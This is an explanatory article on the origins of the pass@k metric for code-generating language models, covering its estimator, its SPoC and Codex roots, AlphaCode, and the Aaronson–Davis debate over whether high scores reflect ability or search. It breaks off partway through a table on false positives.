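# The origins of the pass@k metric in code generation and the early disputes over what it shows

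## How pass@k arose and how it is calculated

Pass@k measures how well a language model writes computer programs. A researcher gives the model a programming problem, draws k complete programs (called samples) from it at random, and runs each one against a set of tests. The problem counts as solved if at least one sample passes all the tests. Pass@k is the share of problems solved this way, or equivalently the chance that at least one of k samples passes, averaged over the problems. At k = 1, this is the success rate of a single try. At k = 100, a problem counts as solved even if 99 of the samples fail.

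Pass@k became standard with Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, OpenAI's paper introducing its code-writing model Codex. Researchers have disagreed ever since about what a high score at large k shows. Some take it as evidence of a real ability in the model, while others credit the search and the tests. Much of the disagreement depends on how the score is calculated and where the metric came from, and the usual account of its origin is slightly wrong.

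### Running code instead of comparing it

Earlier work mostly scored generated code by how closely it resembled a reference solution, a correct program written by a person. Exact match tests whether the two are identical. BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation, counts the short runs of words they share. But the same computation can be written in many ways. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "if (b)" and "if (b == true)", which do the same thing whenever b is a true-or-false value but do not match exactly. Incorrect code can just as easily score well, since changing one symbol can ruin a program but barely change its BLEU score.

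Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues (2020) measured this problem in *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages*. Their system, TransCoder, translates functions between C++, Java and Python. From C++ to Java, only 3.1% of its translations matched the reference exactly, but 60.9% returned the right outputs when run. They also concluded that BLEU correlates poorly with correctness. Their results are slightly better for BLEU than this conclusion suggests, because the two scores rank the six translation directions in exactly the same order. But BLEU is a poor guide to the size of the differences. It is only 5.5 points higher for C++ to Python than for Python to Java (70.1 versus 64.6), while the share of correct translations is 44.5% versus 24.7%.

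Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for many Codex samples on the same problem and found that the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily. The higher-scoring of two samples could easily be the incorrect one.

### SPoC and "success rate at B"

Chen and colleagues credit pass@k to the SPoC paper, by Kulal and colleagues at Stanford. Kulal's team collected 18,356 C++ programs, averaging 14.7 lines, that contestants had submitted to the programming site Codeforces. They then hired 59 crowdworkers to describe the programs line by line in pseudocode, which is plain language that follows the structure of code ("set min_i to i"). The task was to turn the pseudocode back into a working program.

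A translation model proposed 100 candidate lines of C++ for each line of pseudocode and gave each candidate a probability. A search procedure then assembled whole programs, most probable first. In a three-line example from the paper, the best candidates have probabilities 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, so the first program has probability 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.084. It does not compile. Replacing only line two with its second-best candidate (0.3) gives a program with probability 0.063, which crashes. Replacing only line three with its second-best candidate (0.2) gives one with probability 0.056, which also fails to compile. Replacing both lines gives a fourth program with probability 0.042, which works.

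Each such trial compiled a program and ran it once on the example tests, the input and output pairs that a contestant can see (the SPoC paper calls them public tests). At the end of the search, the system submitted a single program, which also had to pass hidden tests that the search had not used. "Success rate at B" was the fraction of cases in which the system produced an accepted program within B trials.

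Taking the top translation of every line succeeded about a quarter of the time. With 100 trials, the best method reached 44.7%, helped by a component that guessed which line had caused a compilation error, since such errors made up 88.7% of failures. The exact baseline is uncertain because the abstract gives 25.6% and the introduction gives 24.6%. The version that Kulal and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference has the same mismatch, but its detailed results support the lower figure. The top translation succeeded on 17.8% of 1,820 programs for unseen problems and on 30.7% of 1,752 programs with descriptions by unseen workers. Those rates cannot average to 25.6%, whether one counts the 186 programs common to both sets once or twice.

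More trials solved more programs, but with diminishing returns. On unseen problems, the method with the error-guessing component solved 28.4% of programs with 10 trials, 34.2% with 100 and 39.2% with 3,000. For 44.8% of these programs, at least one line had no correct translation among its 100 candidates, so the reported limit was 55.2% even with unlimited search.

None of this is quite pass@k, a term that does not appear in the SPoC paper. The search there tries programs in a fixed order, while pass@k assumes random draws. The system also had to choose one program using the example tests before it was evaluated on the hidden tests. In later notation that is closer to 1@B, where n@k means the share of problems solved when a system draws k samples but may submit only n. Pass@k skips this choice and counts a problem as solved if any of the k samples passes the hidden tests, as if an oracle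 had picked the right one.

Follow-up papers in 2020 kept the idea of a budget but described it more loosely. Zhong, Stern and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation*, reported the fraction of problems solved with "a budget of B attempts". They called these submission attempts, which doesn't clearly distinguish trying a program from submitting it. They solved 55.1% of problems within 100 attempts and also used the term "top-100 accuracy". Yasunaga and Liang (2020), in *Graph-based, Self-Supervised Program Repair from Diagnostic Feedback*, used wording closer to the original, "success rate at search budgets B", and reached 48.4% by repairing programs that failed to compile.

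The TransCoder paper states more plainly that one passing candidate is enough. TransCoder produced its candidates by beam search, which keeps the N most probable partial outputs at each step. Lachaux and colleagues counted a function as solved under "Beam N" if at least one of the N candidates passed the unit tests. They also reported a stricter score, "Beam N - Top 1", which counted only the candidate the model rated most probable. For translation from Java to Python with ten candidates, the two scores were 64.4% and 49.0%. Beam N, published a year before the Codex paper, is the same measure as pass@k except that it uses beam search instead of random sampling.

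### Codex and HumanEval

Codex was a GPT language model that OpenAI trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub. To test it, Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 problems. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contains solutions to many published ones, which a model trained on GitHub may have seen. Each problem gives the model the first line of a Python function and a short description of what the function should do, and an average of 7.7 tests per problem check the result.

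Some of their results, with model size in parameters (M for million, B for billion):

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabnine (a commercial autocomplete tool) | 2.58% | 4.35% | 7.59% |
| Codex-12M | 2.00% | 3.62% | 8.58% |
| GPT-J 6B (an openly released model) | 11.62% | 15.74% | 27.74% |
| Codex-300M | 13.17% | 20.37% | 36.27% |
| Codex-12B | 28.81% | 46.81% | 72.31% |

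For the largest model, the abstract gives 70.2% with 100 samples instead of 72.3%. By either figure, a model that fails on more than 70% of single tries finds a working program for more than two-thirds of the problems when it gets 100 tries at each. HumanEval is now obsolete as a benchmark. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI coding, reports that frontier models score 95% or more on it and that most of the remaining error comes from faults in the problems.

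### The estimator

The obvious way to measure pass@100 is to draw 100 samples for each problem and record a 1 if any of them passes and a 0 if none does. This is correct on average, but scoring each problem only 0 or 1 makes it noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number of samples, n, count the c that pass, and calculate the fraction of all possible groups of k samples from the n that contain at least one passing sample.

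Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are C(n, k) groups of k samples. Since n − c samples are wrong, C(n − c, k) of the groups contain nothing but wrong programs. The share of groups with at least one correct program is therefore

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

and the average of this quantity over all problems is the estimate of pass@k. Take five samples, one of them correct, and k = 2. Of the ten possible pairs, six leave out the correct program, so the estimate is 0.4. If fewer than k samples are wrong, every group must include a correct one and the estimate is 1.

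The formula is an unbiased estimator, meaning that its average over repeated experiments equals the true value. Suppose each sample passes with probability p, independently of the others. The true chance that k samples all fail is (1 − p)^k. The number of correct samples equals i with probability C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i), so the average of the failure term is the sum, over i from 0 to n − k, of

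[C(n − i, k) / C(n, k)] × C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i).

Writing out the factorials shows that C(n − i, k) C(n, i) / C(n, k) equals C(n − k, i). Factoring (1 − p)^k out of the sum leaves the terms C(n − k, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−k−i). Each term is the probability of i successes in n − k tries, so together they add up to 1, and the whole expression equals (1 − p)^k, as required. The result also follows without algebra. Any k of the n independent samples are themselves k independent samples, so each group of k gives an unbiased estimate of pass@k, and averaging these estimates introduces no bias.

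The Codex paper used n = 200 for k up to 100 to reduce variance. For example, Codex-12B solved one HumanEval problem with probability 0.005 per sample, which makes the true pass@100 about 0.39. With 100 samples, the score is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.49. With 200 samples, one correct program gives 0.5 and two give 0.75, and the standard deviation falls to about 0.32. A worst-case analysis in *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) finds that an n of two to four times k is sufficient, so 200 samples for k = 100 is at the low end. Because C(200, 100) has 59 digits, the Codex paper's code avoids such large numbers by multiplying simple fractions one at a time. It calculates the ratio of the two counts as the product of (1 − k/i) for i from n − c + 1 to n.

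A shortcut looks just as good. Estimate the single-sample success rate as c/n and put it into the formula for the truth, which gives 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. This comes out too low. The smallest example has p = 0.5 and n = k = 2, where the true pass@2 is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75:

| Correct samples (c) | Probability | Unbiased estimator | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
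| Average | | 0.75 | 0.625 |

The shortcut goes wrong in the middle row. One of the two samples passed, so the pair solved the problem, but the shortcut assumes two draws from the pair with replacement, and a quarter of the time both draws pick the wrong program. In general, 1 − (1 − x)^k curves downward, so its average over a noisy x is lower than its value at the average x (Jensen's inequality). Chen and colleagues found that this gap did not fully close even with n above 5k. Since the gap shrinks as n grows, a laboratory that drew more samples would seem to have a better model.

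The unbiased formula needs at least k samples for every problem. Tironi, Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, avoid this requirement by fitting a distribution of success probabilities to all the problems at once. With 10 trials per problem, they estimated the average of pass@1 through pass@60 with a mean error of 2.86 percentage points, compared with 5.13 for the shortcut. They still recommend the formula from the Codex paper when k samples are available.

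### Why pass@1 does not determine pass@k

If Codex-12B had a 28.8% chance on every HumanEval problem, ten samples would all fail with probability 0.712^10, or about 3%, and pass@10 would be about 97%. The measured value was 46.8%. The difference comes from the spread in difficulty. Chen and colleagues print three problems along with the chance that one sample from Codex-12B solves each, and the other columns here follow from those chances:

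| Problem | One sample | Ten samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to every number in a list | 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sum the odd numbers in even positions | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Undo a rotation of letters in groups of three | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

If three problems each had a 0.36 chance of being solved by a single sample, each would reach 0.99 with ten samples. In this example, though, the easy problem gains almost nothing from more samples and the hard one gains slowly, so nearly all the improvement between one sample and ten comes from the middle problem.

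One must therefore apply the formula to each problem before averaging the results. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes a system that succeeds with probability 0.2 on a task that comes up three-quarters of the time, and 0.8 on another that makes up the rest. Its mean success rate is 0.35. Putting 0.35 into the formula gives a pass@2 of 0.58, but the correct value, the weighted average of the two tasks' pass@2 scores, is 0.51.

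Rankings can change with k for the same reason. In the Codex results, Tabnine is ahead of Codex-12M at one and ten samples but behind it at 100. The margins are one percentage point or less on 164 problems, so this reversal may be noise, but larger reversals are mathematically possible.

Differences in difficulty between problems also affect how fast scores rise at large k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) used 128 mathematics problems and measured the negative logarithm of the success rate, which approaches zero as success becomes certain. On each problem, this quantity fell exponentially with k. When calculated from the average success rate across problems, it fell far more slowly, as a power law, because a long tail of problems had very small chances of being solved on any one attempt.

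### Temperature

A model writes a program one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random according to a set of probabilities. The software calculates these probabilities from the model's raw scores, which it first divides by a setting called the temperature, T. A low temperature concentrates the draws on the most likely tokens, so the sampled programs resemble one another, while a high temperature spreads the draws across more tokens.

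The best sampling temperature depends on k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Suppose that a higher temperature lowers the chance of solving an easy problem from 0.9 to 0.5 and raises the chance of solving a hard one from 0 to 0.02. With a single sample, the higher temperature does worse overall. With 100 samples, at least one is still almost certain to solve the easy problem, and the chance of solving the hard one rises from 0 to 0.87. Pass@k doesn't penalize wrong samples as long as one is right, so trying unusual programs helps when k is large.

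A model's reported pass@1 and pass@100 may therefore come from different sampling temperatures. Using a single temperature for every k usually leaves at least one score below what the model could reach. On APPS, a harder set of contest problems, Chen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 throughout and noted that a lower one could have improved their pass@1.

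## The case that one correct program among many shows ability

Programmers rarely get a hard task right on the first try. They write a version, run it and change it when it fails, and nobody counts the failed versions against them once the program works. In the Codex paper, Chen and colleagues argued that drawing many samples and keeping one that passes the tests approximates this process of repeated attempts and bug fixes. They also pointed to test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests before the program and treat the job as done when the program passes. Few organizations follow this practice strictly, but most require new code to pass tests before they accept it.

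Where tests exist, a failed sample wastes only computing time, and a correct program is no less useful because 99 others failed. For each APPS problem, Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 samples, kept those that passed three example tests, and measured how often a single sample from the remainder was correct. On the introductory problems, this filter raised the rate from 4.1% to 22.8%. Only 25.0% of these problems had any passing program among the 1,000, so filtering recovered most of the problems the model could solve in 1,000 attempts. The hidden tests in APPS accept many wrong programs, which probably makes all three figures too high.

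Repeated sampling is only loosely comparable to human debugging. A programmer uses error messages to revise a program, while Codex generates each sample independently. This makes sampling an inefficient form of trial and error, but it also means that the model wrote any correct sample as a complete program in one pass, without help from its earlier failures.

### AlphaCode

The main evidence for this view is AlphaCode, a system that Li, Choi and colleagues built at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind to enter programming contests and described in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022). In a contest, the solver has to invent the method, whereas HumanEval problems mostly specify what to write. Mike Mirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, had doubted for this reason that a machine would do well. DeepMind's announcement, *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022), quotes him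 as saying that the results "exceeded my expectations".

In "Backspace", a Codeforces problem of medium difficulty, someone types the letters of a string s in order but may press Backspace in place of any letter, which erases the last letter still on the screen. The program must decide whether this can produce a second string, t. AlphaCode's solution compares the two strings from the end. If the last letters match, it moves on to the next pair. If they don't, it drops two letters from s, because pressing Backspace in place of one letter also erases the letter before it.

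For each problem, AlphaCode first uses a language model with up to 41 billion parameters to write as many as a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. The prompt begins with a difficulty rating and topic tags such as "greedy" or "math". Codeforces does not reveal the real rating and tags during a contest, so the system picks them at random for each sample, which makes the samples more varied. In a batch of samples for one problem about prime numbers, the tag "number theory" led to 29 correct programs and "brute force" led to 9.

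The system then runs every sample on the example tests and discards those that fail, about 99% of them. For roughly a tenth of the problems, no sample passes. To choose among the remaining programs, the system runs them on new test inputs written by a second model and groups those whose outputs all match. The grouping doesn't require the correct outputs, which are unknown. Finally, the system submits one program from each group, starting with the largest group, because correct programs tend to give the same outputs while wrong ones fail in many different ways.

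At these average rates, a million samples for a problem like "Backspace" would leave about 10,000 after the example tests. The system would sort up to 8,192 of them into groups and submit at most 10. The hidden tests would therefore check at most one of every 100,000 programs the model wrote. In its announcement, DeepMind described this process as a replacement for the trial and error of human contestants, who debug and rerun a program many times before submitting it.

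Li and colleagues introduced n@k to limit the number of submissions, which is 10 in AlphaCode's main results. The limit imitates the penalty that contests impose for wrong submissions, and it stops a system from trying programs on the hidden tests "an unreasonable number of times". The system must choose its n submissions using only what a contestant can see, so the main results do not depend on an oracle. Li and colleagues also reported pass@k, but they called it an upper bound and wrote that it mostly measures the search.

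### Results on new problems

Li and colleagues tuned the system on 117 validation problems, all published after the training data. These are the shares it solved with 10 submissions:

| Samples per problem | 9B model | 41B model | 41B model with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9% | 16.9% | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 22.6% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 27.1% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 30.1% | 31.8% | 34.2% |

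On 165 still newer problems not used for tuning, the 41B model with clustering solved 29.6% using 100,000 samples, slightly less than the 31.8% in the table.

Li and colleagues also simulated entering ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. They combined samples from the 41B and 9B models and assumed that 7,500 of Google's AI chips would run throughout each contest. On average, AlphaCode ranked in the top 54.3%, just below the middle of the field. Its estimated rating of 1238 was higher than that of 72% of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months. It needed an average of 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved. Removing the limit of 10 submissions per problem improved the average ranking only to the top 48.8%, so repeated tries at the hidden tests explain little of the result.

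The contest results are the better evidence, because Codeforces judged the programs with its own, more thorough tests. Still, the ranking is an estimate that depends on how early in the contest the system would have submitted each program. Under different assumptions, it ranges from the top 48.4% to the top 77.2%. The average covers three runs, but all three used the same samples in a different order. Almost all the problems solved within 10 submissions were easy, rated 1300 or less on a difficulty scale that runs to 3500, and the hardest was rated 1700.

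### What the scaling curves show

In the table, each tenfold increase in samples adds a roughly similar number of percentage points to the solve rate, though the gains shrink somewhat at the end. Li and colleagues call this log-linear scaling. The solve rate is about a + b × log₁₀(k), where k is the number of samples and b is the gain from each tenfold increase. For the 41B model without clustering, b is about 5 points, so ten times as many samples are needed to gain 5 points, and a hundred times as many to gain 10. Li and colleagues concede that sampling soon becomes prohibitively expensive.

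They also found that better models tend to have steeper curves, meaning a larger b. The 9B and 41B models are level at 1,000 samples, but the 41B model is 1.7 points ahead at a million. If its curve is straight between the measured points, the 41B model would need only about 340,000 samples to match the 9B model's score at a million. The gap is just two problems out of 117, but the same tendency appeared across five models with 300 million to 41 billion parameters. This supports the view that pass@k and 10@k reflect ability. Every model faced the same tests and selection procedure, so the differences between the curves must come from the models.

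Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successor to AlphaCode that matched the original's million-sample performance with about 100 samples. It solved 43% of 77 recent contest problems within 10 submissions, compared with 25% for the original. Some of this gain came from a new model that scored the candidate programs, rather than from better programs. Google DeepMind also acknowledged that the system still needed "a lot of trial and error" and cost too much to run at scale.

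OpenAI's results at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school students, show a similar change. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), its o1-ioi system scored 213 out of 600 points at the 2024 olympiad under the official limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions it would have scored 362, just enough for a gold medal. A later model, o3, exceeded both scores on the same problems, earning 396 points with only 50 submissions per problem, chosen from about 1,000 samples without o1-ioi's elaborate selection procedure. One would expect this improvement if success at large k reveals an ability that more training can make reliable, although o3's extra training may have taught it things that o1-ioi could not do at all.

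Within a single sample, the newer model, o3, also often wrote a slow but simple program and compared its outputs with those of its faster program. This was closer to the debugging that Chen and colleagues had in mind.

Heavy sampling remained useful. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, applied a procedure much like AlphaCode's to gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. It scored 332 points at the 2025 olympiad with 50 samples for each part of a problem, and 447 with 5,000, enough for gold. One result was an exception to the rule about steeper curves. The large model Qwen3-235B beat the much smaller gpt-oss-20b with few samples, but gained less from additional ones.

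*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a system that repeatedly tests and revises its programs scored 535 points at the 2026 olympiad under the contestants' time and submission limits. The best human score was 498.

### Whether AlphaCode was guessing

A system that writes a million programs might succeed by trying every standard method for a type of problem and using the tests to pick one that works. If so, the exact wording of the problem should matter little. Li and colleagues tested this by changing the problem descriptions they gave to a smaller model with one billion parameters.

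One problem was to find the largest product of two neighboring numbers in a list, and 17.1% of the samples were correct. When the description was changed to the smallest product, only 0.1% of the samples still solved the original problem. A model that reacted only to the general topic would have kept writing programs for the largest product. When the description was changed to the largest product of any two numbers, neighbors or not, 3.2% solved the original problem. Adding a story about a boy's birthday present to the original task made almost no difference, with 19.4% correct. These figures come from a single problem, and they measure how often the samples solved the original task, not how often they solved the changed ones.

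When Li and colleagues rewrote five problems to make the required method more explicit, the share of correct samples rose on all five, in one case from 3.0% to 15.7%. Another problem described an elaborate series of operations on a list of numbers, which a solver could reduce to a single standard operation on the whole list. Stating that operation outright raised the share of correct samples from 12% to 56%. The model clearly used the description, but the size of these gains suggests that it was much better at implementing a method it was given than at finding one.

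Other changes gave more mixed results. The one-billion-parameter model solved 13.5% of the validation problems with 10 submissions from 1,024 samples per problem. Deleting each word with a probability of 40% cut this to 6.7%. But when Li and colleagues swapped variable names at random, so that the description no longer made sense, the model still solved 10.1%, so it must have relied partly on other clues. Swapping the names hurt larger models relatively more, which suggests that they used the relationships between variables more.

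AlphaCode might also have copied its correct programs from its training data. To check, Li and colleagues submitted one solution from each of their roughly 13,000 training problems to every validation problem, and none worked. They then searched the training data for the longest passages it shared with AlphaCode's correct programs. The overlap was about as large as for human contestants' programs and consisted mostly of routine code for reading input. They also examined 50 programs more closely and found no copied core logic. This rules out copying long passages word for word, but the search would not detect a method that the model had learned from many examples and rewritten.

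### Aaronson's defense

In a February 2022 blog post, *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson defended AlphaCode's result while conceding most of its critics' points. He accepted that AlphaCode generates a million candidate programs and discards nearly all of them, that it had trained on a huge number of contest solutions, and that it solves only about a third of the problems, in an artificial setting. He still called it "absolutely astounding". He wrote that, compared with the AI of his student days, it was as if a dog had begun to hold conversations in English and people were complaining about its grammar.

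His main example was a problem about n singers who live in n towns arranged in a circle. Each singer tours all the towns in order, starting at home. Singer i performs for aᵢ minutes in the first town, twice that in the second, and so on up to n times aᵢ in the last. Given the total minutes of music in each town, bᵢ, the program must find every aᵢ.

A standard method for systems of equations would work, but slowly. AlphaCode found a shortcut. Over the whole tour, each singer performs for aᵢ × (1 + 2 + … + n) minutes, so dividing the total for all towns by n(n + 1)/2 gives S, the sum of all the aᵢ. From one town to the next, every singer's concert grows by that singer's own starting time, except for the singer who lives in the new town, whose concert drops from n × aᵢ to aᵢ. The difference between the two towns' totals is therefore S − n × aᵢ, which gives

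aᵢ = (S − bᵢ + bᵢ₋₁) / n.

For three towns with totals of 12, 16 and 14 minutes, S is 42/6 = 7 and the starting times are 3, 1 and 3. The program also has to recognize when no valid answer exists. One reader objected that DeepMind had picked this example from many, and Aaronson agreed that he would have liked to see the failed attempts too.

In an update, he added a colleague's point that the number of samples needed may grow exponentially with the number of lines in the program, which would limit how long a program the method could produce. The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed in a comment, but noted that the method was still far better than random typing. He guessed that a random string of N symbols would be a correct program with probability something like 2⁻ᴺ. For a program of 606 characters, the median length in AlphaCode's dataset, that is about one chance in 10¹⁸². A million samples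 is very few by comparison, so the model must have greatly narrowed the search.

Aaronson was less patient with commenters who thought such methods were not real progress. He replied that critics could try to show that an impressive performance was an illusion, or ask for a better understanding of why it worked. But if the performance was real, he said, they could not invent philosophical reasons for refusing to count it.

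## The case that the score credits search and the tests

Like Aaronson, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, admired AlphaCode. In *A short comment on AlphaCode* (2022), published the same month, he called it astonishing and its programs intricate and clever, but he thought the search deserved much of the credit. AlphaCode wrote up to a million candidates and threw almost all of them away. Davis compared this to monkeys typing Hamlet, writing that the monkeys were remarkably well trained but that the system still needed a lot of them.

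Davis saw nothing inherently unfair in this method, but he expected the computation it required to grow very rapidly with program length, and he expected the method to fail without the example tests. Li and colleagues themselves documented that some wrong programs passed the hidden tests, a problem for any pass@k score.

### Longer programs

AlphaCode used a million samples per problem to solve 34% of problems with programs of about 20 lines. Davis thought it reasonable to expect the number of samples to grow exponentially with program length. A 200-line program, which second-year computer science students routinely write for coursework, might then need 10⁶⁰ samples.

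The calculation works if each line has the same chance q of being right, independently of the others, and one wrong line makes the program fail. A program of L lines is then correct with probability q^L, so it takes about 1/q^L samples to get a correct one. If a 20-line program takes a million samples, q is about 0.5, and a 200-line program would take (10⁶)¹⁰ = 10⁶⁰ samples.

Small changes in q greatly change the number of samples needed. AlphaCode 2 later matched AlphaCode's results with about 100 samples, which corresponds to a q of 0.79. The same formula gives 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ samples for 200 lines, which is still infeasible but a factor of 10⁴⁰ smaller. With a q of 0.99, a 200-line program would take seven or eight samples. The million is also a poor starting point, because it was AlphaCode's budget for every problem, not the number of samples each one needed.

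The update to Aaronson's post compares AlphaCode to a quantum computer without error correction. Each operation in such a machine may go wrong, so the chance of an error-free run shrinks exponentially as the calculation gets longer. Experimenters can still get an answer by repeating the run many times, but only for short calculations. The comparison also suggests a remedy, since a programmer can correct errors by running the code and fixing what fails.

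Davis wrote that only an experiment could settle how the number of samples needed grows as tasks get longer. Chen and colleagues had run a similar experiment the year before. They made artificial tasks by chaining together simple operations on a piece of text, such as converting it to lowercase or removing every third character. The share of Codex-12B's samples that passed fell by a factor of roughly two to three with each added operation. At that rate, ten more operations would cut the share by a factor of about 1,000 (2¹⁰) to 59,000 (3¹⁰). A hundredfold increase in samples would make up for only four to seven more operations. Chen and colleagues noted that a human programmer who can chain two operations should be able to chain any number.

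This is good evidence of exponential decline in one model, but it doesn't show that the rate of decline is the same for every model, or that it applies to a system that can correct itself. A year after Davis's comment, *Understanding the limits of AI coding* (Hendler, 2023) still described AlphaCode as suited to small coding problems and far from useful for applications with millions of lines.

Later systems changed both the error rate and the procedure. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI's o1 can run its code while working on a single sample, check whether the code compiles and passes the available tests, and revise it. It can therefore repair a mistake instead of writing a whole new program. On Codeforces, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o had a rating of 808, better than 11% of contestants. o1 reached 1673 and o3 reached 2724, which put o3 ahead of 99.8%.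 Better training and the ability to run code both contributed, but the ratings do not show how much each did.

Some systems also use feedback from rejected submissions. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a procedure for the 2025 informatics olympiad that generates 40 candidates per round, for up to 50 rounds on each part of a problem. Each new prompt includes the official judge's verdicts from earlier rounds. Davis's formula assumes that each sample is independent of earlier ones, which is not true here.

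METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has measured the effect of task length more broadly. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put this at around 50 minutes for the best models of March 2025. METR's corrected figure for Anthropic's later model Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, according to a secondary source, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. If a model with a 50-minute horizon had a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, it would complete a 12-hour task about once in 22,000 tries, while Claude Opus 4.6 completes one about half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that progress was still fast in November 2026.

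Even for a single model, success may fall more slowly than Davis assumed. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly with the logarithm of human time. In the usual logistic model, this means the odds of success fall as a power of the task's length, which is much slower than an exponential decline. However, the result is an average over very different tasks, and an average of exponential declines can look like a power law.

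Davis's practical forecast has therefore failed, because current systems can readily write programs of a few hundred lines. His narrower claim, that a fixed model writing whole programs in one pass needs exponentially more samples as they get longer, remains open, though the Codex experiment supports it. Systems that test and repair their code don't test this claim, because they don't write the program in one pass.

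### Dependence on example tests

Davis wrote that AlphaCode would be "completely at a loss" without the example tests, and that its success rate would drop by a factor of about 100. He did not explain the figure, but AlphaCode's filter discards about 99% of samples. If every correct program survives the filter, a surviving sample is about 100 times as likely to be correct as a random one.

The Codex results on APPS allow a rough check, because Chen and colleagues filtered samples for the harder problems as well as the introductory ones:

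| APPS problems | Random sample | Sample that passed the examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 4.14% | 22.78% | 5.5 |
| Interview | 0.14% | 2.64% | 19 |
| Competition | 0.02% | 3.04% | about 150 |

Davis's factor is about right for the hardest problems but far too high for the easy ones, where correct samples are common enough to find without a filter. The ratio for competition problems is uncertain because 0.02% is rounded. The examples also gave the random samples some benefit, since the prompt included one of them.

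One reply is that human contestants see the same examples. Davis agreed that the examples help people understand a problem, settle arguments about its wording and test their programs. He thought people could usually manage without them with a little more work, but he cited no experiment. AlphaCode also had slightly more help than contestants. Two of its developers told Davis that, for problems with several acceptable outputs, its filter compared each program's output with those of successful submissions as well as with the printed answer.

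A reader of Aaronson's blog made the related complaint that AlphaCode could not produce its own examples, so it left the judgment to people. Aaronson answered that it would be a huge deal if programming required only giving a computer a few examples and some English text.

OpenAI's later models depend much less on a filter. On Codeforces, o1-ioi was rated 1807 without one, ahead of 93% of contestants. Rejecting programs that failed the example tests raised this to 2092, and the full selection procedure raised it to 2214. At the 2024 olympiad, 50 random submissions would have scored an average of 156 points, compared with 213 for the submissions the procedure chose. Most of the score therefore came from the model, although o1-ioi could still read the examples and run its code on them.

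*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that o1 had a pass@1 of 63.9% on HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 programming projects that each span several files and come without example tests. This doesn't show how much worse o1 would do on a contest problem without examples, but it clearly didn't need them to solve many of these projects. When o3 checks a fast program against a slow, simple one, it produces the expected outputs itself, whereas AlphaCode's test-writing model produced only inputs.

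Davis also pointed out that people had written AlphaCode's filtering and selection code by hand. In a commentary in *Science*, which GeekWire quotes, the computer scientist J. Zico Kolter found it surprising that AlphaCode had "no explicit built-in knowledge about the structure of computer code". The two remarks are compatible, because Kolter was describing how the system writes programs and Davis how it chooses among them. The hand-written part had nearly disappeared by the time of o3, when OpenAI submitted the 50 samples on which o3 had spent the most computation.

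In March 2022, Davis also suggested that AlphaCode might fail if the input format changed, because all the contest problems he had looked at used the same one, with the number of test cases on the first line. He had no evidence that it would. The projects in HackerRank Astra, many of them web applications, don't use that format, so this doubt does not extend to o1.

Developers have still improved models most in areas where a computer can check the answer. METR's November 2026 update also included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. No test suite can pick out a good answer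 from 100 samples of such work.

### Wrong programs that pass

A wrong program can pass the hidden tests if they miss its error, and more samples make this false positive more likely. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem, but one in 10,000 of its samples is a wrong program that passes. The problem counts as solved about 2% of the time with 200 samples, 63% of the time with 10,000, and practically always with a million. A limit on submissions reduces the risk, because fewer programs reach the hidden tests.

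Li and colleagues checked how common false positives were in three datasets, including CodeContests, which they had built for AlphaCode. From each, they picked 50 problems that their one-billion-parameter model had apparently solved, and examined one passing program per problem by hand:

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Samples per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 200 | 30% | not measured |
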